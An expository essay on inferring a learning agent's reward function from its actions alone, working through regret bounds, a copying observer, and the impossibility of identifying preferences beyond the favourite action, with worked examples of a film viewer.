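# What a No-Regret Learner's Choices Reveal About Its Preferences, and What They Leave Hidden

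## The setting: a learner collects rewards and an observer sees only its actions

Preference inference means working out what an agent values by watching what it does. Economists infer preferences from purchases and travel choices, and computer scientists infer them from demonstrations of a task they want a machine to perform. Most of their methods assume that the agent already knows what is good for it, which is often false.

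A person who joins a film-streaming service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and many of those early choices are mistakes by their own standards. The service sees every choice but not how much the viewer enjoyed the film. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) motivate *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* with a film recommender like this one. They expect the problem to become more pressing as personalised AI assistants try to infer what people want in tasks that people have not yet mastered.

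The viewer is a learner: an agent, human or machine, that acts, receives rewards and improves with experience. The service is an observer (Abdel Sadek and colleagues write "predictor") that sees the learner's actions but not its rewards. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a recommender with the same limited view. The user rejects items that are clearly worse than the alternatives, revises her estimate of an item after accepting it, and never reports the reward. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), the user chooses by estimated enjoyment plus a bonus for items unlike those she has tried, and her estimates become more accurate only as she tries similar items.

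A small example shows the difficulty. Every evening, a viewer watches one film from a catalogue of three, A, B and C, with repeats allowed. The viewer's rewards for the three films are either B-leaning, (1, 0.8, 0.2), or C-leaning, (1, 0.2, 0.8). Film A is the favourite in both cases, but a viewer with B-leaning rewards likes B nearly as much and C hardly at all, while a viewer with C-leaning rewards likes C nearly as much and B hardly at all. An observer who watches for long enough will see the viewer settle on A. If A then leaves the catalogue, the observer needs to know which of the two viewers it has been watching, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a guarantee of successful learning alone is not enough to determine this.

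### Rewards, gaps and regret

An action is one of the options open to the learner, here a film. A state is the situation in which the learner chooses, including whatever affects the rewards and what happens next. The reward function, R*, assigns a number to each action in each state and represents the learner's preferences; the star marks it as the true one. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and a learner's policy changes over time.

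Where choices have consequences, the immediate reward is a poor guide to what the learner should do. The action value, Q, corrects for this by adding the best total reward obtainable afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = R*(s, a) + E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the chances of reaching each possible s′. Suppose a viewer with B-leaning rewards has two evenings left. Watching B tonight unlocks a sequel worth 0.9 tomorrow, while watching A leaves only C, worth 0.2. Then A has value 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and B has value 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so B is the better choice even though A has the higher reward tonight. The plain three-film example has only one state, so tonight's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's, and the reward alone determines which action is best. Statisticians call this kind of repeated choice a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine.

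The gap of an action is how much less it yields than the best action in the same state. For the B-leaning viewer the gaps of A, B and C are 0, 0.2 and 0.8; for the C-leaning viewer they are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Regret adds up the losses over time. After T steps with the actions a₁, …, a_T it is

Reg = T · max R* − Σ R*(a_t)

which is the most the learner could have collected minus what it did collect. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, write it as a sum over actions, each gap multiplied by the number of times the learner took the action. (Their rewards vary at random from one try to the next, so they work with averages.)

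If the viewer watches B, C, A, B and then A six times, the ten evenings include seven of A, two of B and one of C. The B-leaning viewer collects 7 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 8.8 out of a possible 10, a regret of 1.2. The C-leaning viewer collects 7 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 8.2, a regret of 1.8. The observer sees the same ten choices in both cases, so it cannot tell which regret is correct.

If the viewer watches only A from then on, the regret stops growing and the average loss per evening shrinks, reaching 0.012 or 0.018 after a hundred evenings. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss shrinks to zero. Formally, its regret is at most f(T), for some function f such that f(T)/T tends to zero as T grows. The name is a little misleading, because the total regret may keep rising forever. With f(T) = √T, a learner may have lost 10 after a hundred steps and 100 after ten thousand, but its average loss has fallen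 from 0.1 to 0.01. A B-leaning viewer who watched B every second evening for life would not be a no-regret learner, since the average loss would stay at 0.1.

The condition limits the viewer's total loss but doesn't determine which inferior films the viewer tries, in what order or how often. One viewer may incur most of their loss on a film with a gap of 0.8, and another on a film with a gap of 0.2. A lucky viewer may pick A on the first evening, never watch anything else and have no regret.

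With several states, the comparison must account for early mistakes, which can leave the learner in a state where only poor rewards are available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore take the difference between the expected total reward of the best policy, followed from the start of the episode, and that of the learner. This difference includes the rewards the learner misses later because of an early mistake.

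### Inverse reinforcement learning and Russell's question

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This can be more useful than copying the behaviour, because a reward function can still guide choices when circumstances change and the old policy no longer fits.

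Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how economists independently arrived at much the same mathematics while estimating preferences from sequences of choices. In the largest application they know of, researchers at Google Maps fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The model's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

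Every such method needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms assume either that the agent is optimal or that it follows one of two softened versions of optimality, in which it takes better actions more often but never with certainty. In the usual formulation, the observer sees one fixed policy. This is a reasonable description of a commuter on a familiar route but a poor one of the new film viewer. An observer who assumed that the viewer in the ten evenings above was settled but slightly careless would read the counts of seven, two and one as a ranking, with B above C. If the viewer is still learning which films they like, the counts may only reflect which film happened to come up first.

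Stuart Russell, who is also an author of the 2026 paper, introduced the inverse problem to AI researchers in 1998. Guo and colleagues recount that he asked at the time whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". The formulation that took hold two years later assumed optimal behaviour instead, and the question about learners received much less attention.

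Later work that returned to it mostly gave the observer a good deal of help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) the observer sees the successive settings of the learner's policy, together with behaviour sampled at each stage, and looks for a reward function that explains the changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) allows it only states and actions, but assumes that the learner improves in small steps of a known size. Guo and colleagues build their estimators around particular, known learning algorithms. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how far the observer can get with far less: for one of their two kinds of learner, it knows nothing except that the regret is at most f(T). (The other kind chooses in the softened manner just described and has estimates that converge to the truth.)

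### Differences that no choice can show

A reward function is identifiable if the available data determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by treating a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would see with unlimited observation. If two reward functions give the same output, more data from that source cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if both reward functions also lead to the same result in whatever the observer wants to do next.

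Some ambiguity of this kind is always present. Adding 5 to every film's worth changes the B-leaning rewards to (6, 5.8, 5.2). The order, the gaps and the regret of any sequence of choices stay the same, so the viewer has no reason to act differently. To handle this shift, Guo and colleagues tell the observer the best action's value but not which action it is. They note that one could equally well estimate the gaps. In their results on softened choice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the values in each state. Fixing the sum doesn't distinguish the two film viewers, because both sets of rewards add up to 2.

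When choices lead from state to state, the same freedom takes a less obvious form called potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), with zero for the state that ends the episode, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path from a starting state s₀ to the end, the values at intermediate states cancel, so the total reward changes by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every path from s₀, so the best choices do not change.

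The scale of the rewards is the other familiar ambiguity. If the B-leaning rewards are multiplied by ten, an optimal viewer still watches A. A no-regret learner also remains no-regret, because its average regret is ten times as large but still goes to zero. In the softened models, a viewer picks B over C more often when the difference between their rewards is larger, so its choices reveal something about the size of that difference and can reveal a change of scale.

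Shifting the rewards or rescaling them by a positive number preserves the order of the films. The two viewers rank B and C in opposite orders, so neither operation turns one viewer's rewards into the other's.

### Three yardsticks for a guess

In the setting of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the observer guesses a reward function R_t at every step t, using only the actions so far. Asking for a single guess at the end is nearly equivalent, because they show how to convert either kind of method into the other with a modest loss of accuracy. They add up the errors over T steps, where what counts as an error depends on the measure used. The observer does well if the total grows more slowly than T, so that the average error tends to zero.

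The weakest of them is the best-response distance, the reward lost by acting optimally for the guess instead of for the true reward function. One step contributes max R* − R*(a(R_t)), where a(R_t) is the best action according to the guess, so the guess affects the distance only through its top choice.

A more demanding measure compares how two imperfect agents would behave, one with the guessed rewards and one with the true ones. Each picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), the Boltzmann rule, where the rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher rewards. The error is the KL divergence between the two policies. For distributions p and q this is Σ p · log(p/q), the average of log(p/q) over actions drawn from p, which is zero only if p and q are identical. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take the guessed policy as p, so the error is large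 when the guessed policy puts a lot of probability on actions whose true rewards are low.

The strictest measure of the guess is its largest error over all actions, max |R*(a) − R_t(a)|. If this is small, the guess is nearly right about every film.

The table shows all three for a viewer whose true rewards are the B-leaning (1, 0.8, 0.2), with β = 1. The Boltzmann rule then picks A, B and C about 44, 36 and 20 per cent of the time. The figures in the table are errors for a single step.

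| Guess for (A, B, C) | How it differs from the truth | Best-response distance | KL divergence | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5.8, 5.2) | 5 added throughout | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (2, 1.6, 0.4) | all values doubled | 0 | 0.034 | 1 |
| (0.8, 1, 0.2) | A and B exchanged | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0.2, 0.8) | B and C exchanged | 0 | 0.098 | 0.6 |

"Weak" and "strong" refer to how much a guess has to get right to score zero, not to the size of the numbers. The guess that swaps A and B has the smallest non-zero KL divergence in the table, although it is the only guess that has the wrong favourite. The large error in the top row comes entirely from the harmless shift, so the largest error is meaningful only after a convention fixes the constant. With several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues weight the KL divergence and the largest error so that states the learner seldom visits count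 for less.

The bottom row is the C-leaning viewer. An observer that makes this guess every evening has zero error by the best-response distance, but it is wrong by 0.6 about each of the two films the viewer would turn to if A were gone.

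## What a regret bound does tell the observer

An observer can find the viewer's favourite film by copying the viewer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works for any no-regret learner when there is only one state.

At the first step the observer has seen nothing, so it picks any action b and guesses a reward of 1 for b and 0 for everything else. At each later step t it guesses 1 for a_{t−1}, the learner's previous action, and 0 for the rest. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best-response distance D over T steps satisfies

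D = [max R* − R*(b)] + Σ (t = 2 to T) [max R* − R*(a_{t−1})]

≤ 1 + Σ (t = 1 to T) [max R* − R*(a_t)]

≤ 1 + f(T)

The second line replaces the first guess with the worst possible one and adds the gap of the learner's last action, which cannot be negative. The rest is the learner's regret, which is at most f(T). The observer's average loss therefore tends to zero along with the learner's average regret.

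Suppose the observer's blind first guess is C in the earlier ten-evening example (B, C, A, B and then A six times). Its favourites are then C, B, C, A, B and then A five times. The two Bs and two Cs give a total loss of 2.0 whichever viewer the observer is watching, which is within the limits of 2.2 for the B-leaning viewer and 2.8 for the C-leaning one.

The observer doesn't need to know f, or anything about how the learner learns, but it also finds out very little. Its usual guess, (1, 0, 0), is off by 0.8 for each viewer's second-best film.

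### One guess instead of a series

An observer often needs a single final answer, and the easiest way to get one is to pick a guess at random from the series. The expected loss of that guess is the average loss of the series, which is at most 101/10,000, or about 0.01, when T = 10,000 and f(T) = 100. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use the same argument for a learner that must finish by recommending an action. If the learner recommends one of its past choices at random, the expected gap of the recommendation equals the learner's expected regret divided by the number of steps.

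Averaging the guesses avoids the randomness and does no harm under the largest-error measure, but it can do much worse under the best-response distance. Suppose the true rewards are (1, 0, 1) and the observer has made two guesses, (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9, 1). Each guess ranks one of the best films first, so choosing by either one loses nothing. Their average is (0.5, 0.9, 0.5), which ranks film B first, even though its true reward is 0.

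Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead choose the action that was most often the top choice in the series. Among |A| actions, the most frequent one must appear at least T/|A| times, and each appearance adds its gap to D. Hence

gap of the final choice ≤ |A| · D/T

For three films and the figures above, this is 3 × 101/10,000, or about 0.03. The factor of |A| reflects a worst case that can occur. Suppose two films tie for best, the third is worth 0.0299 less, and the viewer watches the third 3,334 times and each of the others 3,333 times. The regret is about 99.7, within the limit of 100, yet the film watched most often is the worst of the three.

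The conversion also works in the other direction. An observer with a good method for making a final guess can produce a series of guesses by rerunning the method from scratch at every step. If the method's error after any number of steps T is at most 1/√T, the errors of the series add up to at most 199 after 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for the final guess's error bound multiplied by 10,000.

When rewards vary at random, low regret also makes it harder to identify the best action. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the more slowly regret grows, the more slowly a final recommendation can improve, even for someone who sees every reward. If regret grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, the expected gap in reward between the recommended action and the best one can shrink only like a power of that number. Trying every action equally often makes the gap shrink exponentially but causes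 much more regret. An observer that sees only the choices has less information, so it can't beat this limit.

All of this assumes that the observer only watches. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that intercepts a person's choice and acts in their place. A robot that passes on every choice unchanged does exactly as well as the person would alone. A robot that always takes the person's most frequent choice also does well if the person chooses the best action most often while the robot acts this way. But this rule can fail if the person is a greedy learner, who always picks whatever has given the best results so far. After some bad luck, the person and the robot may both settle on an option of known value and never try the other one again, even if it is better. A greedy learner can also get stuck like this alone, so the failure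 doesn't contradict the result for the robot that passes on every choice. It does show that an observer that acts on its guesses can change what the learner finds out.

### What the choice counts say about the other films

An observer that knows the value of f(T) can say more. Written action by action, with N(a) for the number of times the learner took action a, the regret limit is

Σ gap(a) · N(a) ≤ f(T)

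No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and

gap(a) ≤ f(T)/N(a)

Suppose the viewer watches A 9,580 times, B 400 times and C 20 times over 10,000 evenings, with regret of at most 100. Then B's gap is at most 100/400 = 0.25. This rules out the C-leaning viewer, for whom B's gap is 0.8 and these choices would give a regret of 324. It doesn't rule out the B-leaning viewer, whose regret would be 96, which is within the bound. The limit on C's gap is 100/20 = 5, which adds no information because no gap can exceed 1.

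The limit shows that B cannot be much worse than A, but not that B is worse at all. A viewer who likes all three films equally has no regret whatever they watch, so no set of viewing counts can rule out a gap of zero. To conclude that C is bad because the viewer rarely watched it, the observer must also know something about how the viewer explores.

The observer also can't resolve near-ties for first place. A's gap is at most 100/9,580, or about 0.0104, so A is either the best film or very close to it. If the rewards were (0.99, 1, 0.8), B would be the favourite and the viewer's regret would be 99.8, just within the limit. With f(T) = √T, if the viewer keeps watching A almost every evening for a million evenings, the limit on A's gap falls to about 0.001, which rules out those rewards. The observer can never resolve an exact tie, but then it makes no difference which film they name.

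If the regret limit holds at every step and not only at the end, the timing of the choices matters too. Suppose the regret after t evenings is at most √t, and the viewer watched B all 400 times within the first 1,000 evenings. The regret by then was at most 31.6, so B's gap is at most 31.6/400, or about 0.08, which neither of the two viewers fits.

These calculations need an actual number for f(T). Knowing only that f(T)/T tends to zero puts no limit on the regret after 10,000 evenings. For some algorithms the number is available. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews exponential weights, a method that multiplies up the probability of actions with high past payoffs. With k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, a suitably tuned version has an expected regret per round of at most

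2h · √(ln k / n)

For three films and 10,000 evenings, this bounds the total regret at about 210, so a viewer who watched B 400 times would have a gap of at most 0.52 for it. But the model assumes that the learner sees after each round what payoff each action would have given, which a film viewer does not. The guarantee also covers the average over possible runs, while the observer usually sees only one. If the expected regret is at most 210, Markov's inequality guarantees only that a regret of 324 or more has a probability of at most 65 per cent, so a single run no longer rules out the C-leaning viewer.

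An observer without a trustworthy f(T) can still report that the viewer lost 96 if B-leaning and 324 if C-leaning. Hartline describes how economists apply methods of this kind to auction bidding data to find every combination of preferences and regret that fits the observed play.

### Several states and irreversible choices

When there are several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer copy the action the learner last took in the current state. Their Corollary 1 bounds the best-response distance by |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. They give no separate proof and say that the argument for one state also applies here. The reasoning seems to be that the observer makes one blind guess per state and that each guess adds at most 1 to the distance.

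Whether it does depends on how one counts losses when early choices affect later states. Standard regret, also called external regret, measures how much better another action would have done in the situations the learner actually met. Policy regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for the learner, measures how much better the alternative would have done if played from the beginning, including its effect on later situations. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced the term in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. In their example, if the learner's first action is y, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does; otherwise it loses nothing. A learner that starts with y has no standard regret, because no later action would have helped, but its policy regret grows with every round. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still draws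 this distinction for opponents that adapt to the learner's recent policies.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues judge the observer by the same kind of replay. When there are several states, their distance compares the best policy with a run from the start in which the observer's guess at each step determines the action at that step.

The corollary fails under this definition in a simple case that they do not discuss. At the start, the learner can go left or right, and it can never switch afterwards. The left branch gives a reward of 1 at every step, including the first, and the right branch gives 0. The learner goes left at once and has no regret, so f(T) = 0. The observer must make its first guess before seeing anything. If it guesses that the learner will go right, the replayed run enters the right branch and stays there, however good the later guesses are. The distance over 10,000 steps is then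 10,000, but the corollary allows only 3 when there are three states.

A cleverer first guess doesn't help. If the two branches' payoffs are swapped and the learner immediately goes right, an observer that has seen nothing must still make the same guess, so it is wrong either in this world or in the original one. Choosing the guess by coin toss reduces the expected loss only to 5,000.

The corollary requires only that this particular learner has low regret. A learner starting from nothing couldn't know which branch is better, but this one may already know, or it may ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem of choosing without that knowledge "Heaven or Hell" and uses it to show that no learner can guarantee a high reward in such a world without further assumptions. The paper also constructs a learner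 that consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations, and proves that, under standard assumptions, both its average regret and the rate at which it asks questions go to zero even when some mistakes are permanent.

The failure is also narrower than one might assume from the figure of 10,000. If the learner enters the wrong branch with probability p, its policy regret is p × 10,000, so a limit of 100 means p is at most 0.01. The observer can therefore identify the better branch from the learner's first move with at least 99 per cent reliability. An observer that guesses only once, after watching the whole episode, guesses left and loses nothing.

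Learning theorists usually address this problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues list the common versions: the world resets periodically, every state can be reached from every other, or regret is measured only against what was still possible in the states the learner reached. A reset every ten steps would cut the observer's loss in the two-branch case to 10.

For an observer that copies, being able to return is not sufficient. Suppose the learner can stay at home, which pays 1 per step, or leave for a second place, which pays nothing and from which it can come back in one step. The learner always stays home. The observer's first guess is to leave, and its arbitrary guess for the second place is to wait there. It corrects the guess about home after one step, but by then the replayed run is in the second place, where the learner never goes, so nothing corrects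 the other guess. The run waits there for the rest of the episode. (An observer that knew the map could head back home, but this would no longer be pure copying.)

Imitation learning, in which a machine copies an expert's actions without seeing rewards, has the same difficulty. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes how small early deviations can take the imitator into situations where it has no good example to follow. Some methods address this by asking the expert what to do in the states the imitator has reached. The reward lost through a mistake then depends on the recoverability parameter μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. In the example of leaving home, μ is only 2 because an expert would come straight back, but the observer has no expert to ask.

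The copying proof does extend to several states if one judges each guess only in the state where the learner currently is. Let the loss be the difference in action value between the best action and the guess's top choice, and suppose that action values do not depend on how many steps remain. After the first visit to a state, every loss of the observer repeats one that the learner incurred on its previous visit, and the learner's losses add up, in expectation, to its policy regret. The blind guess on the first visit costs at most μ, taking the best policy as the expert, so the expected total is at most

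μ|S| + f(T)

If μ is as large as T, as in the two-branch case, this limit is uninformative. With one state and rewards between 0 and 1, μ is at most 1 and the limit is again 1 + f(T).

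## Why the other preferences stay hidden: different rewards, same behaviour

A copying observer learns the viewer's favourite film but nothing reliable about the other two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in a few lines that no method can do better for every no-regret learner.

Suppose a learner with n actions takes the first one at every step. Its regret is zero under every reward function that puts this action first, alone or tied. Two such reward functions are

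R₁ = (1/n, 1/n, …, 1/n)

R₂ = (1, 0, …, 0)

Under R₁ the learner is indifferent between all its actions, and under R₂ it cares only about the first. It behaves identically in both cases, so an observer that sees only actions must make the same guesses in both. Write ‖x‖ for straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By the triangle inequality, going from R₁ to R₂ by way of a guess R_t is at least as long as going directly:

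‖R₁ − R_t‖ + ‖R_t − R₂‖ ≥ ‖R₁ − R₂‖

Over T steps, the observer's total error if R₁ is true and its total error if R₂ is true therefore add up to at least T · ‖R₁ − R₂‖, so the larger of the two is at least half of this. The distance between R₁ and R₂ is √(1 − 1/n), so with three actions the observer's total error is at least about 0.41T under one of the two rewards. This is Lemma 1 of the 2026 paper.

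The inequality holds however the observer arrives at its guesses, even if the observer has unlimited computing power and knows f(T) exactly. If the observer guesses at random, the same inequality applies to its expected errors.

Proposition 2 is the corresponding result for the largest error over all actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive it from Lemma 1 in one line, using the fact that the straight-line distance is at most √n times the largest error. The argument also works directly on the largest error, because that obeys the triangle inequality too. Suppose the B-leaning viewer, with rewards (1, 0.8, 0.2), and the C-leaning viewer, with (1, 0.2, 0.8), both watch A every evening. Their rewards differ by 0.6 for B and for C, so for one of the viewers the observer's errors add up to at least 0.3T, or 3,000 over 10,000 evenings.

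The lower limit for these two viewers cannot be raised, because an observer that guesses (1, 0.5, 0.5) every evening is wrong by exactly 0.3 about each of them. That guess is the safest, but it is useless for deciding which film to offer when A is gone. Measured by the best-response distance, the copying observer would lose at most 0.8 in total over the same 10,000 evenings, all of it on the first guess, made before it has seen any choices.

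R₁ and R₂ differ by more than the harmless shift. They have the same sum, as the two viewers' rewards do, so fixing the sum doesn't tell them apart. Even ignoring any constant that the observer adds to a guess, the two viewers' rewards are still 0.6 apart, because a constant that brings them closer on B pushes them further apart on C.

One could object to R₁ on other grounds, since a learner that is indifferent to everything has no preferences to infer. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note the equivalent problem for games: a payoff table full of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium. An observer may reasonably assume that the learner cares about something. This doesn't help with the two film viewers, who each have a single favourite and a definite order for the rest. (With only two actions, knowing the favourite does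 settle the order, and only the size of the gap stays hidden.)

### The missing step for the KL divergence

Proposition 1 extends the result to the KL divergence between Boltzmann policies, but the published proof skips a step. It combines an inequality for probability distributions, KL(p‖q) ≥ ½‖p − q‖², directly with Lemma 1. Lemma 1 is about rewards, though, and two reward functions can be far apart and still produce the same policy. For example, adding 5 to every film's worth moves the reward function a distance of about 8.7 but leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged.

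The result survives if one compares policies from the start. Let q₁ and q₂ be the Boltzmann policies for the two candidate reward functions, and p_t the policy for the observer's guess. Then

KL(p_t‖q₁) + KL(p_t‖q₂) ≥ ½‖p_t − q₁‖² + ½‖p_t − q₂‖² ≥ ¼‖q₁ − q₂‖²

The first step applies the inequality twice. The second holds because the sum of the squared distances from p_t to two fixed points is smallest when p_t lies halfway between them. Adding up T steps and taking the larger of the two totals gives an error of at least

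(T/8) · ‖q₁ − q₂‖²

At β = 1, the two viewers' Boltzmann policies differ only in B and C. One viewer chooses B with a probability of about 36 per cent and C with about 20 per cent, and the other has these two probabilities swapped. The squared distance between the policies is about 0.053, so the total error over 10,000 evenings is at least 66 for one of the viewers. The true minimum is about 245, which the observer achieves by guessing (1, 0.5, 0.5) every evening.

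The argument holds only if β is above zero. At β = 0 the Boltzmann rule chooses at random whatever the rewards are, so every guess is perfect by this measure. If β is very large, the total still grows in proportion to T, but it can be tiny. At β = 50, the total for the same guess is only about 0.45 over 10,000 evenings, because both policies choose A almost every time.

### Learners that must first find out what they like

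The learner in the proof only ever takes the first action, and a learner that doesn't know its rewards can't safely do this. If the true rewards were (0, 1, 0), its regret after T steps would be T. The proof still holds, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues require low regret only under the learner's actual reward function. They note that a no-regret learner could, in principle, pick the best action immediately and never switch. But the example looks like a technicality, because a learner that has low regret whatever its rewards are has to explore, and its exploration might reveal the rest of its preferences.

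When rewards are fixed, as in the 2026 paper, a viewer can watch every film once and then watch the best one every time after that. Watching the best film adds no regret, and watching any other film adds at most 1. With n films, the regret is therefore at most n − 1 for every reward function between 0 and 1, no matter how long the viewer continues. The B-leaning and C-leaning viewers both watch A, B and C in turn and then A every evening after that, and both have a regret of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. A viewer who follows this procedure can produce only three sequences of choices, one for each film they might settle on. The observer can therefore learn only which film has the highest reward, and the lower limit of 0.3T still applies.

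Committing at once isn't always reckless either. A viewer who knows that no film can be worth more than 1 can settle on A on the first evening, after finding that it is worth exactly 1.

If the viewer's enjoyment of a film varies from one evening to the next, a single viewing is not enough. Guo and colleagues give a counterexample for this case called explore-then-commit. The learner chooses at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then sticks with the action that has the highest average reward. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that a close relative of this method, which tries each action N times, has low regret. After N tries, the average reward of an action is very likely to be within √(2 log T / N) of its true value. The action that the learner commits to can then be worse than the best one by at most twice this amount. Up to constants, the regret is at most

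n · N + T · √(log T / N)

The first term is the regret from exploring, and the second is the regret from committing to a slightly worse action. A larger N increases the first and reduces the second, and they balance when N is about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The total regret then also grows like T^(2/3), so the average regret goes to zero for every set of rewards.

Suppose each viewing is either a success, worth 1, or a failure, worth 0, and the rewards in the example are the probabilities of success. Over 10,000 evenings, exploration lasts about 464 evenings, or about 155 for each film. The expected regret is about 155 for each viewer, an average of 0.0155 per evening. During exploration, the viewer's choices have the same distribution whatever the rewards are. Only the final choice depends on the rewards, and the probability that either viewer commits to a film other than A is less than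 one in a trillion.

Guo and colleagues remark that ranking actions is easier than estimating their values, since an observer can order them by how often the learner chose them. This works for the learners they build estimators for, but in explore-then-commit the counts for B and C differ only by chance. Even an observer who knew the viewer's exact algorithm would have no evidence about which film comes second. Guo and colleagues conclude that estimation is possible only if the learner's choices change when the gaps change.

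Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to noisy rewards. Explore-then-commit shows that the impossibility result does, but it is an inefficient way to learn. Slivkins also analyses a learner that abandons an action once the evidence against it is strong enough. Its regret grows only like √T, ignoring logarithms, because its exploration responds to the rewards it has seen. An observer may be able to exploit this dependence on past rewards.

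### The older ambiguity about optimal agents

A similar ambiguity appears when the agent already knows what it likes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and treats the size of this set, or "degeneracy", as a key difficulty. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward function.

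A reward function belongs to the set if no action has a higher action value than the one the agent takes. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this kind of condition as a recipe for generating the whole set. Choose any number V(s) for each state and any penalty of zero or more for each action that the agent never takes. The reward is then

R(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − penalty(s, a)

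where the penalty is zero for actions that the agent does take. (In an episode of fixed length, V and the penalties may also vary from step to step.) The V terms are only potential shaping. The penalties are a more serious matter, since they are the gaps in action value, and the policy determines only that they are not negative.

With one state and A's reward fixed at 1, the possible gaps for B and C form a square with sides from 0 to 1. The B-leaning viewer's gaps are at (0.2, 0.8) and the C-leaning viewer's are at (0.8, 0.2). If an optimal viewer watches only A, their gaps could be anywhere in the square. A no-regret viewer who makes the same choices could also have gaps slightly outside it, because a regret limit doesn't rule out B or C being slightly better than A.

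So assuming that the agent is still learning can't by itself reveal more than assuming that it is optimal, but it does prevent a false conclusion. An optimal agent takes only actions that are best or tied for best, so an observer that assumed optimality would conclude from a single evening of B that B is as good as A. If the viewer tried each film once, this observer would conclude that the viewer likes all three equally.

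Watching the learning can also shrink the set of compatible rewards. The viewing counts that ruled out the C-leaning viewer earlier, 400 evenings of B and 20 of C with a regret of at most 100, remove more than three quarters of the square. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) similarly reports that, for agents that don't learn, adding data from imperfect experts to an optimal expert's data can greatly reduce the number of compatible reward functions. But the indifferent viewer's corner, where both gaps are zero, always remains.

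To rule out this corner, the observer would need a lower limit on the learner's loss, but a no-regret guarantee gives only an upper limit. In the ten-evening example, where the possible losses were 1.2 and 1.8, knowing that the viewer lost at least 1.5 would be enough to tell the two viewers apart. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers experts whose loss lies between a lower and an upper limit, and still finds that many reward functions fit.

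*Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) reports small examples in which an observer infers more from a person who is learning than from one whose behaviour is constant. However, the observer in these examples has a model of how the person learns, which is much more information than a limit on the person's regret.

Even with such a model, the informative period may be short. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies learners whose choice probabilities reveal how large they currently believe the gaps to be. Once such a learner has settled on one action, many different beliefs about the gaps produce almost the same behaviour, so ten thousand more evenings of A would add almost nothing to what the observer knows about B and C. The paper therefore measures its method only on rounds in which the learner takes an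 action other than its eventual favourite and had a reasonable chance of taking either that action or the favourite.

Many methods resolve the remaining ambiguity by choosing one reward function from the set. Ng and Russell proposed picking one that makes the observed policy look as superior as possible to other policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does something similar with imperfect demonstrators, maximising their advantage over a policy that is known or assumed to be much worse, such as choosing at random. For a viewer who always watches A, with rewards between 0 and 1, maximising the advantage over random choice gives (1, 0, 0). This is the copying observer's usual guess, and it is further from both viewers' rewards than the cautious (1, 0.5, 0.5). Nothing the viewer did favours this reward function over the others in the set. Barbara and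 colleagues prefer to estimate the whole set and leave the choice to whoever uses it, which at least keeps the ambiguity visible.

### Every method fails for some learner

The impossibility result means that for every method of guessing, there is some no-regret learner and some reward function for which the error grows in proportion to T. Other no-regret learners may still reveal their preferences, and some environments may force them to. For example, if A were missing from the catalogue on enough evenings, a viewer with low regret would have to choose sensibly between B and C as well.

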